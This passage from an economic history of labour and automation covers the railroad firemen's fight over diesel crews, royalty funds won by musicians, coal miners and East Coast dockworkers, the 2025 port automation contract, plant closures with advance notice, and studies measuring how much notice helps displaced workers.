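In November 1965 the union demanded most of the jobs back. It would let some daylight yard and branch-line engines run without a fireman, but only where the railroad would otherwise have had to hire one. The union itself was now proposing attrition for those jobs. The railroads refused to discuss the demand on its merits. When the award lapsed at the end of March 1966, the union struck 12 railroads according to Emergency Board No. 177, or eight major ones according to the National Mediation Board (1967). A court injunction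 ended the strike within days.

The appeals court ruled the following year that the old rules had not returned. Under the Railway Labor Act, existing working rules stay in force until the two sides have gone through every step for changing them. The same requirement that had kept firemen on the engines from 1959 to 1964 therefore kept them off after 1966.

The court did find that the railroads had broken the law by refusing to bargain over future rules. It also held that runs created after the award still came under the 1950 agreement and needed a fireman. Judge Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, was still ruling on disputes over these new runs in 1971.

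### Safety as a bargaining position

Throughout the dispute, the union mainly argued that a diesel locomotive was not safe without a fireman. At Emergency Board No. 177's hearings in July 1970, the union's economists presented charts linking a rise in accidents to the loss of firemen since 1964, and doctors testified about the strain on engineers who worked without a fireman. Engineers and firemen described their working conditions and said that the title "fireman" no longer fit the job. The union added that firemen made the railroads more efficient and that the railroads drew their engineers, who were becoming scarce, from among the firemen.

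The railroads replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with whether a fireman was in the cab. They said efficiency had improved and new technology had made firemen even less necessary than in 1963. They also said that restoring 18,000 jobs would add $233 million to the $179 million they were already spending on firemen in 1969. The total, $412 million, was about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income.

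The board agreed with the railroads, as the neutral members of every earlier board had. It considered most of the union's evidence repetitive and the new material not compelling enough to change the conclusion. Arbitration Board 282 had found no support for the charge, "frequently and irresponsibly made", that firemen did nothing useful, but it said the brakeman in the cab could do the same work. A rise in accidents after 1964 could have had other causes, since the railroads were changing much else at the time.

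The safety argument may have made a settlement harder to reach. A union that says trains will crash without its members can't easily name a price for their jobs. The longshoremen's leaders had called their work rules property that employers could buy, while the firemen's leaders defended theirs as protecting the public. Yet the firemen's leaders made concessions on daylight jobs, which suggests they did not think every fireman was essential.

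### A merger makes a settlement possible

In January 1969 the firemen's union merged with three others, including the brakemen's main union, to form the United Transportation Union, which had more than 262,000 members. The engineers' union stayed out. Mediation in the first half of 1970 produced an outline under which the railroads would combine the jobs of fireman and brakeman, stop hiring firemen, and let the old post disappear by attrition. This would have been very difficult to agree on earlier, and Emergency Board No. 177 attributed its feasibility to the merger.

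This fits Parker's observation that a union covering many occupations accepts automation more readily than a craft union. In the merged union, firemen could become brakemen without leaving the union, and most members were not firemen.

The 1970 talks broke down over a side issue, the use of portable radios. The union struck three railroads on July 7, and Nixon appointed a board the same day. It recommended the combined job and urged the two sides to leave the radios for later. Under the board's plan, no fireman would lose his employment, and men whom the award had pushed into worse jobs could choose again by seniority on a single day. The union would stop opposing the repeal of state laws that fixed crew sizes. The two sides were also discussing how to share the savings, but the board had no figures and made no recommendation on that issue.

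The railroads and the union finally settled on July 19, 1972, with agreements on manning and training. The United Transportation Union's *National Training Agreement* (1997) gives the training terms. New firemen would take a paid course of up to six months to become engineers, and anyone who failed the final examination twice would lose his job. People who were not already qualified could become engineers only by this route. The union had lost its claim that every freight diesel needed a fireman, but it had won jurisdiction over entry to the engineer's job, which diesels had not threatened.

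### Rail unions that took attrition

Other railroad workers had older models to follow. The Washington Job Protection Agreement of 1936 covered workers harmed when railroads merged or combined operations. A worker moved to a lower-paid job received a temporary allowance to make up the difference, and one who lost his job could choose between a continuing allowance and a lump sum. The railroads also paid relocation expenses and covered losses on the sale of a house. Although the agreement did not cover automation, its terms were easy to copy.

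In 1962, a strike by telegraphers stopped the Chicago & North Western for a month, and an arbitrator, Sylvester Garrett, settled the dispute. According to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*, the railroad had to discuss layoffs with the union and give 90 days' notice, but could make the final decision itself. Telegraphers who lost their jobs would receive 60 percent of their annual earnings for up to five years. Time expected the settlement to have little immediate effect, and the railroad's chairman had already eliminated about 600 of the jobs.

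In September 1964 six unions of railroad shop workers extended the principles of the Washington agreement to jobs lost through new technology. The firemen's union had accepted similar protection that June on a smaller issue, the crews of self-propelled track machines. Clerks, track workers, telegraphers, signalmen and dining-car workers reached a job security agreement in February 1965. It covered nearly 300,000 people and let the railroads cut jobs by attrition, but by no more than 6 percent a year.

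### Did refusing leave the firemen worse off?

Senior firemen did better than the telegraphers because they kept their employment for life, while a displaced telegrapher got part of his pay for at most five years. The most junior firemen did worse, with no more than about six months' severance. The middle group is harder to compare. A comparable job with five years of protection was worth more than the telegraphers' allowance to a fireman who got one, but the railroads found only 1,200 such jobs.

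The clerks and track workers, whose job cuts were limited to 6 percent a year, provide the closest comparison. At that rate, eliminating 60 percent of the jobs would take ten years if the limit applied to the original workforce and about fifteen if it applied to the remaining workforce. The railroads eliminated that share of the firemen's jobs in less than two years. If the firemen had won the same limit in November 1959, about a third of their jobs would have gone by the spring of 1966 instead of 60 percent, and nobody would have had to be dismissed.

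Refusal kept the railroads from cutting any positions under the new rules for more than four years. Measured in total years of work, and assuming a steady pace of cuts under the award, the firemen as a group were ahead of where the 6 percent plan would have left them until about the end of 1968, and behind after that. The delay helped the older men, who were close to retirement, but younger men lost their jobs because of it.

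The railroads might not have offered such terms in 1959. Most of the clerks and track workers were still doing necessary work, so reducing their numbers slowly cost less than it would have with the firemen. By 1965 both sides had also seen the firemen's dispute last more than four years and lead to an act of Congress, which may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive.

The firemen also had an unusual problem with the third premise, a gain to share. The dockworkers could offer shipping lines faster adoption of new methods, but the railroads already had their diesels and could save only the firemen's pay. In the payment formula, s was then roughly the firemen's wages and d was those wages minus what they could earn elsewhere, so the gain to divide was roughly their earnings in another job.

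In 1959 the railroads themselves were the best source of other jobs for firemen, hiring 6,000 new brakemen that year, according to Emergency Board No. 154. A fireman who filled one of those vacancies would have saved his employer a whole salary and lost little himself. Three years of hiring at that rate would have absorbed all 18,000 men, though vacancies were not always in the right place and the industry was shrinking. But firemen and brakemen had separate seniority lists and belonged to different unions, which did not merge for another ten years.

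## Payments tied to the machine's output

The New York typesetters' guarantee covered 1,785 specific people. When the last of them leaves, the publishers will owe nothing, however much money their computers save. Under a royalty, the employer pays for each record, ton or container that the new method produces or handles, no matter who is working there. The payments grow with output, and if every contract renews them, they can continue after everyone who worked there when the machine arrived has left. But the union has to decide who gets the money, and the people who lost their work may no longer be members.

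The West Coast dockworkers' first fund shows how much the form of payment can matter. It cost employers $5 million a year when their ports handled about 20 million tons of cargo, or 25 cents a ton. Keesling's figures imply enough tonnage that a royalty at that rate would have raised about $10 million in 1970 and $14 million in 1977. Employers paid $6.9 million in 1970, and the second fund had ended by 1977. The fixed sum would have been better for the workers if trade had slumped.

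Musicians, coal miners and East Coast dockworkers all won royalties between 1943 and 1960.

### Musicians stop making records

In the 1920s and 1930s, movie theaters and radio stations replaced live musicians with recorded sound. A 1909 copyright law gave composers a right to payment when someone reproduced their music, but performers had no such right. The record companies also had no legal way to limit what a radio station or jukebox owner did with a record after buying it. The musicians' one advantage was that somebody had to play on each new record.

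James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, announced in June 1942 that members would stop recording. According to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), record companies stockpiled master discs before the ban began that summer, then tried to record in Cuba and Mexico. Even so, Decca gave in after about a year. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until late 1944, shortly after Petrillo turned down an appeal from President Roosevelt to end the strike. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record, about 1 percent of the retail price. By 1947 the royalties had raised $4.5 million, which the union divided among its roughly 700 local branches to hire musicians for free public concerts.

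That year Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which prohibited employers from paying money to a union, with exceptions such as jointly run welfare funds. The record companies stopped the royalty on December 31, 1947, and the musicians stopped recording the next day. This second ban lasted almost a year, until the two sides agreed to send the money to an independent trustee. The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a lawyer who had previously bargained for broadcasters. Senator Taft approved the plan before anyone signed it. Stockholders later sued to stop the payments, but in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959) the federal district court in New York ruled that they were legal because the trustee did not represent the union.

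The new Music Performance Trust Fund also spent its money on free concerts, and it had to pay union rates to union and non-union musicians alike. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the fund's allocations grew from $900,000 in fiscal 1950 to $7.37 million in fiscal 1970. In fiscal 1969 the fund employed 396,700 musicians for 35,970 performances, or about 11 per performance, so the total probably counts the same people many times.

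By the District Court's figures, the trustee made more than 1.35 million payments in the first ten years, averaging less than $12 each. A theater musician who had lost a full-time job to sound films could earn an occasional evening's pay from the fund, but so could an amateur who had lost no work.

### The players who earned the royalty

None of this money went to the musicians who played on the records. *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), a history published by the recording musicians' own association, describes the musicians' revolt. In 1954 the record companies raised the basic rate of $41.25 for a three-hour session by 10 percent, the first raise in eight years. Petrillo sent the whole raise to the trust fund. In 1955 he did the same with the $25 that each soundtrack musician had received when a studio sold a film to television.

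A 1956 Reader's Digest article, which Burlingame quotes, said the fund had divided $2.08 million among 179,000 people the previous year, or about $11.60 each. Many of them were dentists, merchants or machinists who played only occasionally. Small branches could outvote New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, where most of the professionals lived, so Petrillo had good reason to spread the money widely. Burlingame's sources were mostly Petrillo's opponents, but the average payment he reports is close to the one in the court record.

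Petrillo had also introduced a charge on television. From 1951, a producer who wanted union musicians to record the music for a show had to pay 5 percent of the show's budget into the trust fund. For a half-hour show that cost $50,000, this came to $2,500 on top of the musicians' pay. Producers who used music recorded in England, Germany or Mexico paid nothing into the fund. By 1955 about four-fifths of filmed television shows were using foreign recordings.

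The record royalty and the television charge went to the same fund but had opposite effects on employers. A record company owed the royalty on every record it sold from a union session, so it couldn't avoid paying once it had made the record. A television producer owed the charge only for hiring live musicians, so the charge increased the saving from doing without them (s in the payment formula).

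In February 1956 the Los Angeles branch, led by the trumpeter Cecil Read, rebelled. The union expelled Read and some of his supporters. They sued, and eventually settled for about $3.5 million. In 1958 they formed a rival union, which won the right to represent musicians at the big film studios by 580 votes to 484. The new union dropped the 5 percent charge in return for a promise of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a series. Within two years most of the foreign music had disappeared from American television.

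The old union adopted many of its rival's ideas and won back the studios in 1960, and the two unions made peace in 1961. In 1964, more than 20 years after the first ban, a new contract with the record companies gave half of the royalty to the musicians who had played on the records.

Recording musicians still receive these payments, though the amounts depend on sales. Local 802 AFM's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) warned New York players to expect smaller checks because people were buying fewer CDs. Record companies now also pay a small share of their streaming revenue into the funds, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026). Someone who had accepted a lump sum in 1943 would have had no claim on revenue from streaming, which nobody could have foreseen.

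### Forty cents a ton

The coal miners' royalty began as a demand in 1945, when John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, asked the mine owners for 10 cents on every ton of coal to pay for medical care. The owners refused, and The West Virginia Encyclopedia records that the miners walked out on April 1, 1946. President Truman seized the mines, and the government, acting as the employer, agreed to 5 cents a ton. By October 1952 Lewis had raised the royalty to 40 cents. He also effectively controlled the fund that received the royalty, because he was one of its three trustees and a close ally held the neutral seat.

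Unlike the dockworkers, Lewis had not given up a work rule in exchange for money. But Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund* describes him as committed to labor peace and to mechanizing the industry, and the royalty rose eightfold while owners were bringing in machines. The number of working miners in the union fell from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and about 90,000 in the early 1960s.

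The fund greatly helped men the industry had already harmed. Its doctors searched the Appalachian coalfields for injured miners, some of whom had not left their beds in 20 years. By the end of 1955 it had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 disabled men, of whom 6,500 went back to mining and nearly 21,000 found other work or became self-employed. It also built ten hospitals and paid pensions. Time reported that the first pensioner, a 62-year-old who had started in the mines in 1895, got $100 a month.

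A royalty of 40 cents a ton can protect a miners' benefit fund against machines, because the fund collects the same amount whether ten men dig the coal or two, but it doesn't protect the fund when customers buy less coal. In the late 1950s the industry slumped while machines were still replacing miners. The rate stayed at 40 cents, so the fund had less income just as more people needed help. In 1960 it withdrew the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year, along with those of thousands of widows and other dependents. In 1962 the fund put its hospitals up for sale, and a Presbyterian mission board bought them for $8 million, almost all of it federal money. Miners struck in protest because nobody had consulted them.

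Only companies that had signed the union's contract paid the royalty, and for a time the fund denied pensions to miners whose last employer had not signed. A miner who lost a union job to a machine and then worked at a small non-union mine could therefore be refused a pension, even if his work had brought the fund royalties for decades. The fund refused a miner named Shelby Collins a pension under this rule, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit called arbitrary in *Shelby Collins v. United Mine Workers of America Welfare and Retirement Fund* (1970).

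The trustees could enforce the royalty against companies that had signed. They sued one mine operator, F. Arnold Lowry, for unpaid royalties, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favor, according to the opinion on Leagle. Protecting the money from the union itself was harder. Tony Boyle, a later union president, kept between $14 million and $75 million of it in accounts that earned no interest, at a bank the union controlled. After 17,000 miners and widows sued, a judge ordered new trustees in 1971.

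### New York's guaranteed year

East Coast dockworkers, who belonged to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), won both a royalty and an income guarantee. The guarantee began in the port of New York, where a long strike in 1962 and 1963 ended with a request for the Department of Labor to study the work. The department recommended that employers cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17, move workers more freely between jobs, and in return guarantee the men at least 75 percent of their usual yearly earnings.

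The two sides agreed in February 1965, after another walkout and the use of the Taft-Hartley Act's emergency procedures. Their four-year contract reduced the gang to 18 men in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967. Every longshoreman who worked at least 700 hours in the year from April 1965 was guaranteed at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, or about 31 hours a week. After a strike in 1968, mainly over containers, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week. A man who found only 1,200 hours of work could then draw pay for the other 880.

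New York's guarantee was much better timed than the West Coast's. It reached a full working year in April 1969, as containers were taking over the port, whereas the West Coast union gave up its guarantee in 1966, shortly before containers destroyed the jobs. New York's guarantee was also more expensive for employers when work disappeared. The West Coast employers' cost was capped at a fixed sum, but New York employers had promised a number of hours, so their cost rose with every idle man. However, the number of people who could claim under the 1965 terms could only shrink, because claimants had to have worked in one particular year.

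New York's union, the ILA, seems to have benefited from not selling its rules before the machines came. Container ships and cranes are expensive, and owners lose a great deal when they stand idle. According to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*, this made shipping lines willing to pay generously to avoid strikes. This hold-up problem favored the ILA because the lines could not easily avoid union ports. London's printers, by contrast, faced an employer that had built a plant to run without them.

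### A dollar on each ton in a container

The container royalty came out of a dispute that the two sides sent to arbitration. On November 16, 1960, a month after the West Coast agreement, a panel headed by Emanuel Stein ordered shipping companies to pay for containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The charge rose with the degree of mechanization, from 35 cents a ton on an ordinary ship to 70 cents on a partly converted one and $1 on a ship with more than two hatches or 40 percent of its space fitted for containers. From October 1961, either side could ask for a new rate if containers were eliminating many more jobs than before, or hardly any.

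Very few agreements had such a clause, which would have prevented the West Coast union's mistake of 1966. The ILA added further charges instead of raising the original one. The *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the East and Gulf Coast employers' group, lists the charges that apply until 2030.

| Charge | Rate per ton | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
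| 1960 and 1977 royalties | $2.00 | Cash for eligible dockworkers |
| 1971 royalty | $1.00 | Health care |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | Health care |
| Fund No. 5 | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday plans |
| Freight station fund | $0.25 | Union container packing and training |
| Total | $5.60 | |

The 1960 royalty is still $1 a ton. Consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since then, so it is worth less than a tenth of what it was, and even the total of $5.60 is worth much less than $1 was in 1960. Growth in cargo has hidden this loss. A royalty set as a percentage of sales, like the musicians', would have risen with prices automatically.

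The cash royalties go to current dockworkers. Suppose a port handles 10 million tons of container cargo, which generates $20 million from the two royalties. If 4,000 dockworkers share it, each receives $5,000 a year, and if automation cuts the workforce to 2,000, each receives $10,000. Workers who keep their jobs therefore gain from both the extra cargo and the smaller workforce. Those who lose their jobs need other support, such as New York's income guarantee. But unlike the West Coast fund, the royalty has no cutoff date for new workers, so a dockworker who starts now can eventually qualify.

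Royalties are vulnerable when cargo can go elsewhere. Teddy Gleason, the ILA's president from 1963, got shipping lines that used ILA labor in one port to agree to use it in every port they called at where the union was present. This kept container ships from moving down the coast to avoid union labor. Bulk cargo and goods shipped without containers had no such protection. After the union won large raises in 1983, companies that handled those cargoes turned to non-union workers. The Journal of Commerce later reported that the southern branches had still not recovered.

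The union has also cut the charge to keep some container traffic. In 2015 it accepted 55 cents a ton instead of $5.10 on Caribbean cargo in Florida and Gulf ports, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2025). Under the USMX contract, the employers and the union reimburse the local royalty funds for the lost income in equal shares up to $4 million a year, and the employers pay anything above that.

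### The 2025 contract

In October 2024 the ILA struck every major port from Maine to Texas for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Its members went back to work with a promise of a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. But Fortune (2025) reported that the deal depended on settling the dispute over automation by January 15. The two sides reached agreement a week before the deadline and signed the contract in March 2025.

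The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires on September 30, 2030, but the ban covers only machines "devoid of human interaction". Employers may install cranes that move and stack containers in the yard largely by themselves, as long as a dockworker controls the loading of ships and trucks. They must assign at least one operator to each new crane when ships and trucks are being served at the same time. At a terminal in New Jersey, workers had been handling several cranes each by video, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, nonetheless announced "full protection against automation" in a union statement.

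For technology it does not ban, the contract sets out a procedure.

1. The employer gives written notice, describes the effect on jobs, and certifies that it has not yet bought the equipment.
2. It has 120 days to negotiate staffing with the local union.
3. If they fail, a national committee has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee fails, the issue goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing.

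This takes about seven months plus the time for the hearing. In the earlier example of 200 workers and a machine that saves $10 million a year, a seven-month delay would be worth about $4 million. The rule against buying first matters more than the delay because it avoids the hold-up problem. A company that breaks the rules owes the local royalty fund $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the company refuses to acknowledge the violation.

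Employers argue that the cranes create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing them, with an equal increase in hours worked. If that is right, the cranes saved no labor per container there and were useful mainly because they fitted more containers onto the same land. A royalty on tonnage would then be unusually good for workers, since both their jobs and their payments would grow. However, this is only one terminal, and the employers chose it as their example.

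The contract also restored full royalties on all cargo. Employers had kept half of the money above a tonnage limit, and Labor Notes estimated that getting that money back could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. The union takes 10 percent of royalties in dues, but only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay. A dollar of royalties therefore brings the union about 11 times as much in dues as a dollar of wages, which gives its leaders a reason to favor more cargo over more jobs when the two conflict.

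### Guarantees and royalties compared

| | Job or income guarantee | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace more workers than expected | Employer pays more, unless the contract caps the cost | Payment per unit is unchanged |
| Output falls or moves to non-union sites | Promise stands while the employer survives | Payments fall |
| Duration | Until the last covered worker leaves | As long as each contract renews it |
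| Who can benefit | Insiders | Insiders and newcomers, or anyone else the union chooses |
| Checking that the employer pays | Each worker can see it | Someone must inspect the books |

Lewis acknowledged that the mine owners could end the fund whenever a contract ran out by refusing to continue it. They didn't, and GAO (1992) described successor trusts that were still paying pensions and health benefits to retired miners. The record royalty has survived for about eight decades and the container royalty for more than six. Employers seem to find it easier to keep paying a small, familiar charge, whose real value falls with inflation, than to face a strike over removing it.

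Enforcement is the part of a royalty agreement that needs the most care. In 1948 the musicians' union won the right to inspect the record companies' books and to suspend its labor contract with any company that did not pay. In 2013 the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund distributed $7,785,000 from a settlement of its audit claims against major record companies, covering the years through 2011. The law can also stop a royalty. An act of Congress ended the musicians' first one in 1947, and a judge blocked the West Coast dockworkers' container charge in 1972. Under the East Coast contract, if the royalties ever become impossible to pay in their present form, the shipping lines must raise the same amount some other way.

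A job guarantee protects someone whose work is about to disappear better than a royalty does. Neither the musicians' nor the miners' royalty reliably reached such people, although the miners' fund greatly improved the lives of many who had been injured. A royalty does more for workers who come later and for a union that can't predict how far a technology will spread. New York's dockworkers had both, so they did not have to guess which they would need. They could get both because their union covered the ports that the ships might otherwise have used.

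## What notice does when workers cannot refuse the machine

The musicians, miners and dockworkers who won royalties could all stop work that their employers needed. Most workers who learn that their jobs will disappear can't do that. A warning helps them only if they can use the time to find another job, retrain or move to another plant. Several American employers gave months or years of notice to workers who could do little to delay the change. What happened to those workers gives some idea of how much notice helps by itself.

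### Armour's closing plants

In the 1950s Armour was losing business to small rural packers that paid non-union wages and used newer methods. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the large meatpackers responded by closing plants in cities and opening smaller, highly automated ones in the countryside. A strike puts little pressure on a company that already wants to close the plant, so the unions bargained mainly over what would happen to the workers.

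The committee that Armour and its two unions set up in 1959 had four company members, four union members and a neutral chairman. Its $500,000 fund was too small to compensate everyone, so the committee concentrated on retraining and transfers to other Armour plants. Attrition could not help, because most plants dismissed everybody at once. Many of the workers were older and had little schooling, and only about one in ten had a recognized skill, usually in maintenance.

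In 1961 the unions won 90 days' notice of a closure, and in 1967 they won six months'. During the notice period, employment agencies could find out what the workers could do and what jobs the town had, and schools could set up courses. Armour could also release people early to start a new job.

| City | Year of closure | Eligible to transfer | Transferred permanently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
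| Fort Worth | 1962 | 800 | 3 | under 1% |
| Sioux City | 1963 | about 1,040 | 183 | 18% |
| Kansas City | 1964 | 1,616 | 182 | 11% |
| Omaha | 1968 | 1,230 | 215 | 17% |

A Fort Worth worker who transferred gave up his separation pay, which averaged $2,840 there, and could not get it back if he disliked the new town or job. After Fort Worth, workers gained "flowback rights", which let them try the new plant for a few months and, if they changed their minds, collect their separation pay and the cost of moving home. In Kansas City, 229 people transferred on these terms and 47 did not stay. Without the right to return, many of the other 182 might never have gone.

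The closures differed in other ways too. Workers at Omaha had less to give up, because their separation pay averaged $1,800, compared with about $2,000 across all the closures. Black workers and other minorities made up 75 percent of Armour's workforce in Kansas City and 5 percent in Sioux City. Those in Kansas City faced moves to all-white rural areas, which may be why fewer people transferred from there than from Sioux City.

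The length of notice seems to have mattered less than the terms of the transfer. Fort Worth closed after the 90-day clause was in the contract, so its workers probably had about as much warning as those in Sioux City, yet almost none of them moved. Omaha's workers had six months' notice but transferred at the same rate as Sioux City's.

At Omaha, 1,600 people lost their jobs. About 500 took transfers or pensions, another 500 found local work without claiming unemployment benefits, and around 600 did neither. The union thought notice and severance pay helped but were not always adequate, and it kept campaigning to end the closures.

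Workers elsewhere had similar trouble. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Case Studies of Displaced Workers* followed nearly 3,000 people who lost their jobs between 1960 and 1962 at a refinery and at plants that made car equipment, glass jars, floor coverings and iron castings. All the employers except the refinery gave two to six months' notice. Six to 21 months after the layoffs, only two-thirds of the workers had jobs and nearly a quarter were still looking for work. In five of the six areas, their unemployment rate was more than five times the local rate. Most of those who had found work earned less per hour than before, and at least a quarter of them had taken a cut of 20 percent or more.

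The Bureau had no comparison group of workers who received no notice, so workers might have done even worse with less warning. But two to six months' notice clearly did not protect most of them from a loss. One company announced a $100,000 retraining fund soon after announcing the shutdown, then never used it. It had concluded that more than 70 percent of the people who signed up had no reasonable prospect of a job even after training.

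Two of the five companies offered transfers. One let workers keep their seniority, which protected them from layoffs at the new plant, while the other carried over only pension and vacation rights. A much larger share of workers accepted the first offer, although its plant was twice as far away. As at Armour, workers were more willing to move when they risked less by moving.

### When the employer plans for attrition

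The refinery instead used its early warning to reduce layoffs. It stopped hiring three years before the first layoffs, and people who quit or retired vacated more than half of the jobs it meant to cut. It also paid workers over 51 to retire early. One in six of the people who left took this offer, and each saved a younger worker's job.

The Bell System, the group of telephone companies that AT&T owned, did much the same when customers began to dial their own long-distance calls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics studied four of its offices. Each estimated up to two years ahead how many operators it would need after the change, and stopped hiring permanent staff up to a year ahead. Temporary workers and overtime filled the gaps until the new equipment started, and operators postponed their vacations. The company then offered a transfer to another office to every regular employee it no longer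 needed. Only a few women lost their jobs, because their families kept them from moving. They received severance pay and first claim on new openings.

The Internal Revenue Service managed a larger change in a similar way. Over nine years it moved the processing of tax returns to computers, which eliminated or relocated nearly 11,000 jobs in its district offices. It promised early on to avoid layoffs, and it paid people's costs of moving and selling their houses. Very few had to leave or move against their will.

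Both employers had other offices that needed staff and could afford to keep extra workers for a while. Armour was closing whole plants in a shrinking part of its business, so it had far fewer jobs to offer. An early start is therefore most useful to workers whose employer is stable or growing and has already decided to avoid layoffs.

### What became of the telephone operators

The automation of local calls came before long-distance dialing and was a much bigger change. Until about 1920, operators, nearly all of them young white women, connected every local call on the Bell network by plugging wires into a board. Then AT&T began to install equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and thousands of local newspaper articles to find out when each American city switched.

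A company needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for automation, because it had to get regulators' approval, hand out new telephones and print new directories. Operators could hardly have been surprised, but they could do little about it because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s.

In principle, attrition could have absorbed most of the job losses, and in many cities all of them. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and at that rate a company that hired no permanent replacements for two years would have had only 36 of every 100 still working there.

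Feigenbaum and Gross found that many operators still suffered. They traced about 27,000 operators in cities of up to 100,000 people from one census to the next, ten years later, using family trees compiled by genealogists because most women changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood, then checked whether operators did worse relative to these neighbors in cities that had switched than in cities that had not.

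- Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators ten years later.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job.
- Those still working were about 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and the typical pay in their occupations was about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

High turnover hid these losses. Most operators would have left within a few years anyway, but a minority had made a career of the work, and they lost the most. A 1933 government report that Feigenbaum and Gross cite surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the change, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work elsewhere, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had no job.

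The next generation of young women did not see their employment rate fall when their city switched, because typing, secretarial and restaurant jobs grew enough to replace operating. They adjusted less easily in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. The long-serving operators, who had no union to protect them, bore the loss. This reverses the pattern on the docks and at the newspapers, where unions protected the insiders and the newcomers lost out.

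### Measuring the effect of notice

Neither Armour's records nor the census can separate the effect of notice from everything else that happened to these workers. That requires comparing people who had notice with similar people who did not, and in the 1980s many American workers had none. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Plant Closing* (1986), a review for Congress, used a survey of employers with more than 100 workers that had closed a plant or made mass layoffs. Blue-collar workers got an average of seven days' notice, with two weeks in unionized plants and two days in plants without a union. A full program of counseling, training and job placement took two to four months to prepare, so for most workers it could not have been ready in time.

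An early study, *Advance Notice Provisions in Plant Closing Legislation* (1988), used a 1984 government survey of people who had lost their jobs and found that those given notice were more likely to avoid unemployment entirely. But employers had chosen whether to give notice, and those that did may have had more employable workers or treated them better in other ways. *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness* (Ruhm, 1992) corrected for this and concluded that earlier research had greatly overstated the benefit. It estimated that notice shortened joblessness by only two to five working days. Women, nonwhite workers, heads of households and people in areas of high unemployment gained more.

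Notice seemed to do more for pay. Ruhm (1994), in *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings*, found that three to five years after losing their jobs, workers who had received as much notice as the law now requires earned about 10 percent more than those who had not. If anything, employers had warned workers who were likely to earn less, so the gap was not simply a result of warning those with the best prospects. But Ruhm was not sure that notice caused the difference, because employers who gave it often provided other help.

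More recent work relies on changes in the law, which individual employers do not choose. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) examines state notice laws between 1993 and 2019. A state law made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to get at least 30 days' notice. Long notice lowered the chance of being out of work immediately after a layoff by 4 to 7 percentage points, with the largest effect among low-skilled workers. The evidence for lasting benefits was weaker. Overall, the evidence suggests that notice in the United States helps people move to their next job somewhat faster but falls far short of replacing what they lose.

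### Longer notice in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden, where notice is much longer. Swedish law requires up to six months' notice, depending on how long a worker has been with the employer. Many contracts for private-sector office workers add six months for those over 55 with at least ten years' service. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, compared office workers who were just over 55 when they got notice with those who were just under. The two groups were alike in other respects, so a sudden difference at 55 most likely comes from the extra notice.

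Workers above the cutoff got an average of 2.6 months more notice, on top of 6.7 months. They stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost that much less time without a job, so they started their next job at about the same time as workers below the cutoff. Their pay fell 6 percent when they changed jobs, instead of 9 percent. Over two years, these gains were worth 1.6 months' pay. By the third year the two groups were earning the same.

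About a quarter of the 1.6 months came from larger severance payments. Swedish employers may pay a worker to accept shorter notice, and many did. The right to notice therefore works like a small legal power to refuse. Workers can't use it to keep a machine out, but they can delay their dismissal unless the employer pays them to leave sooner. American employers may make the same kind of deal, but their workers have far fewer days of notice to give up.

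Cederlöf and colleagues used a second comparison to separate the effects of notice and severance pay and see which helps workers more. Workers under 55 received larger severance payments when more of the colleagues dismissed with them were over 55, apparently because the union bargained for the whole group. An extra month of notice cut time without a job by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent. Severance worth about a month's pay lengthened the time without a job by 1.5 months and did not raise later pay. People seem to search better while they still have a job. For the same amount of searching, employed people found jobs at a rate 12 to 29 percent higher than unemployed people.

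These were long-serving office workers in their fifties, and Cederlöf and colleagues acknowledge that such workers may benefit more than most from notice. The figures also come from layoffs in general. When automation is eliminating an occupation everywhere, a worker has fewer similar jobs to look for, so an extra month of notice is probably worth less.

### What notice costs the employer

Employers object that notice leads the workers they most need to leave and the rest to work less. Business representatives told the Office of Technology Assessment that requiring notice by law could also scare off customers and lenders.

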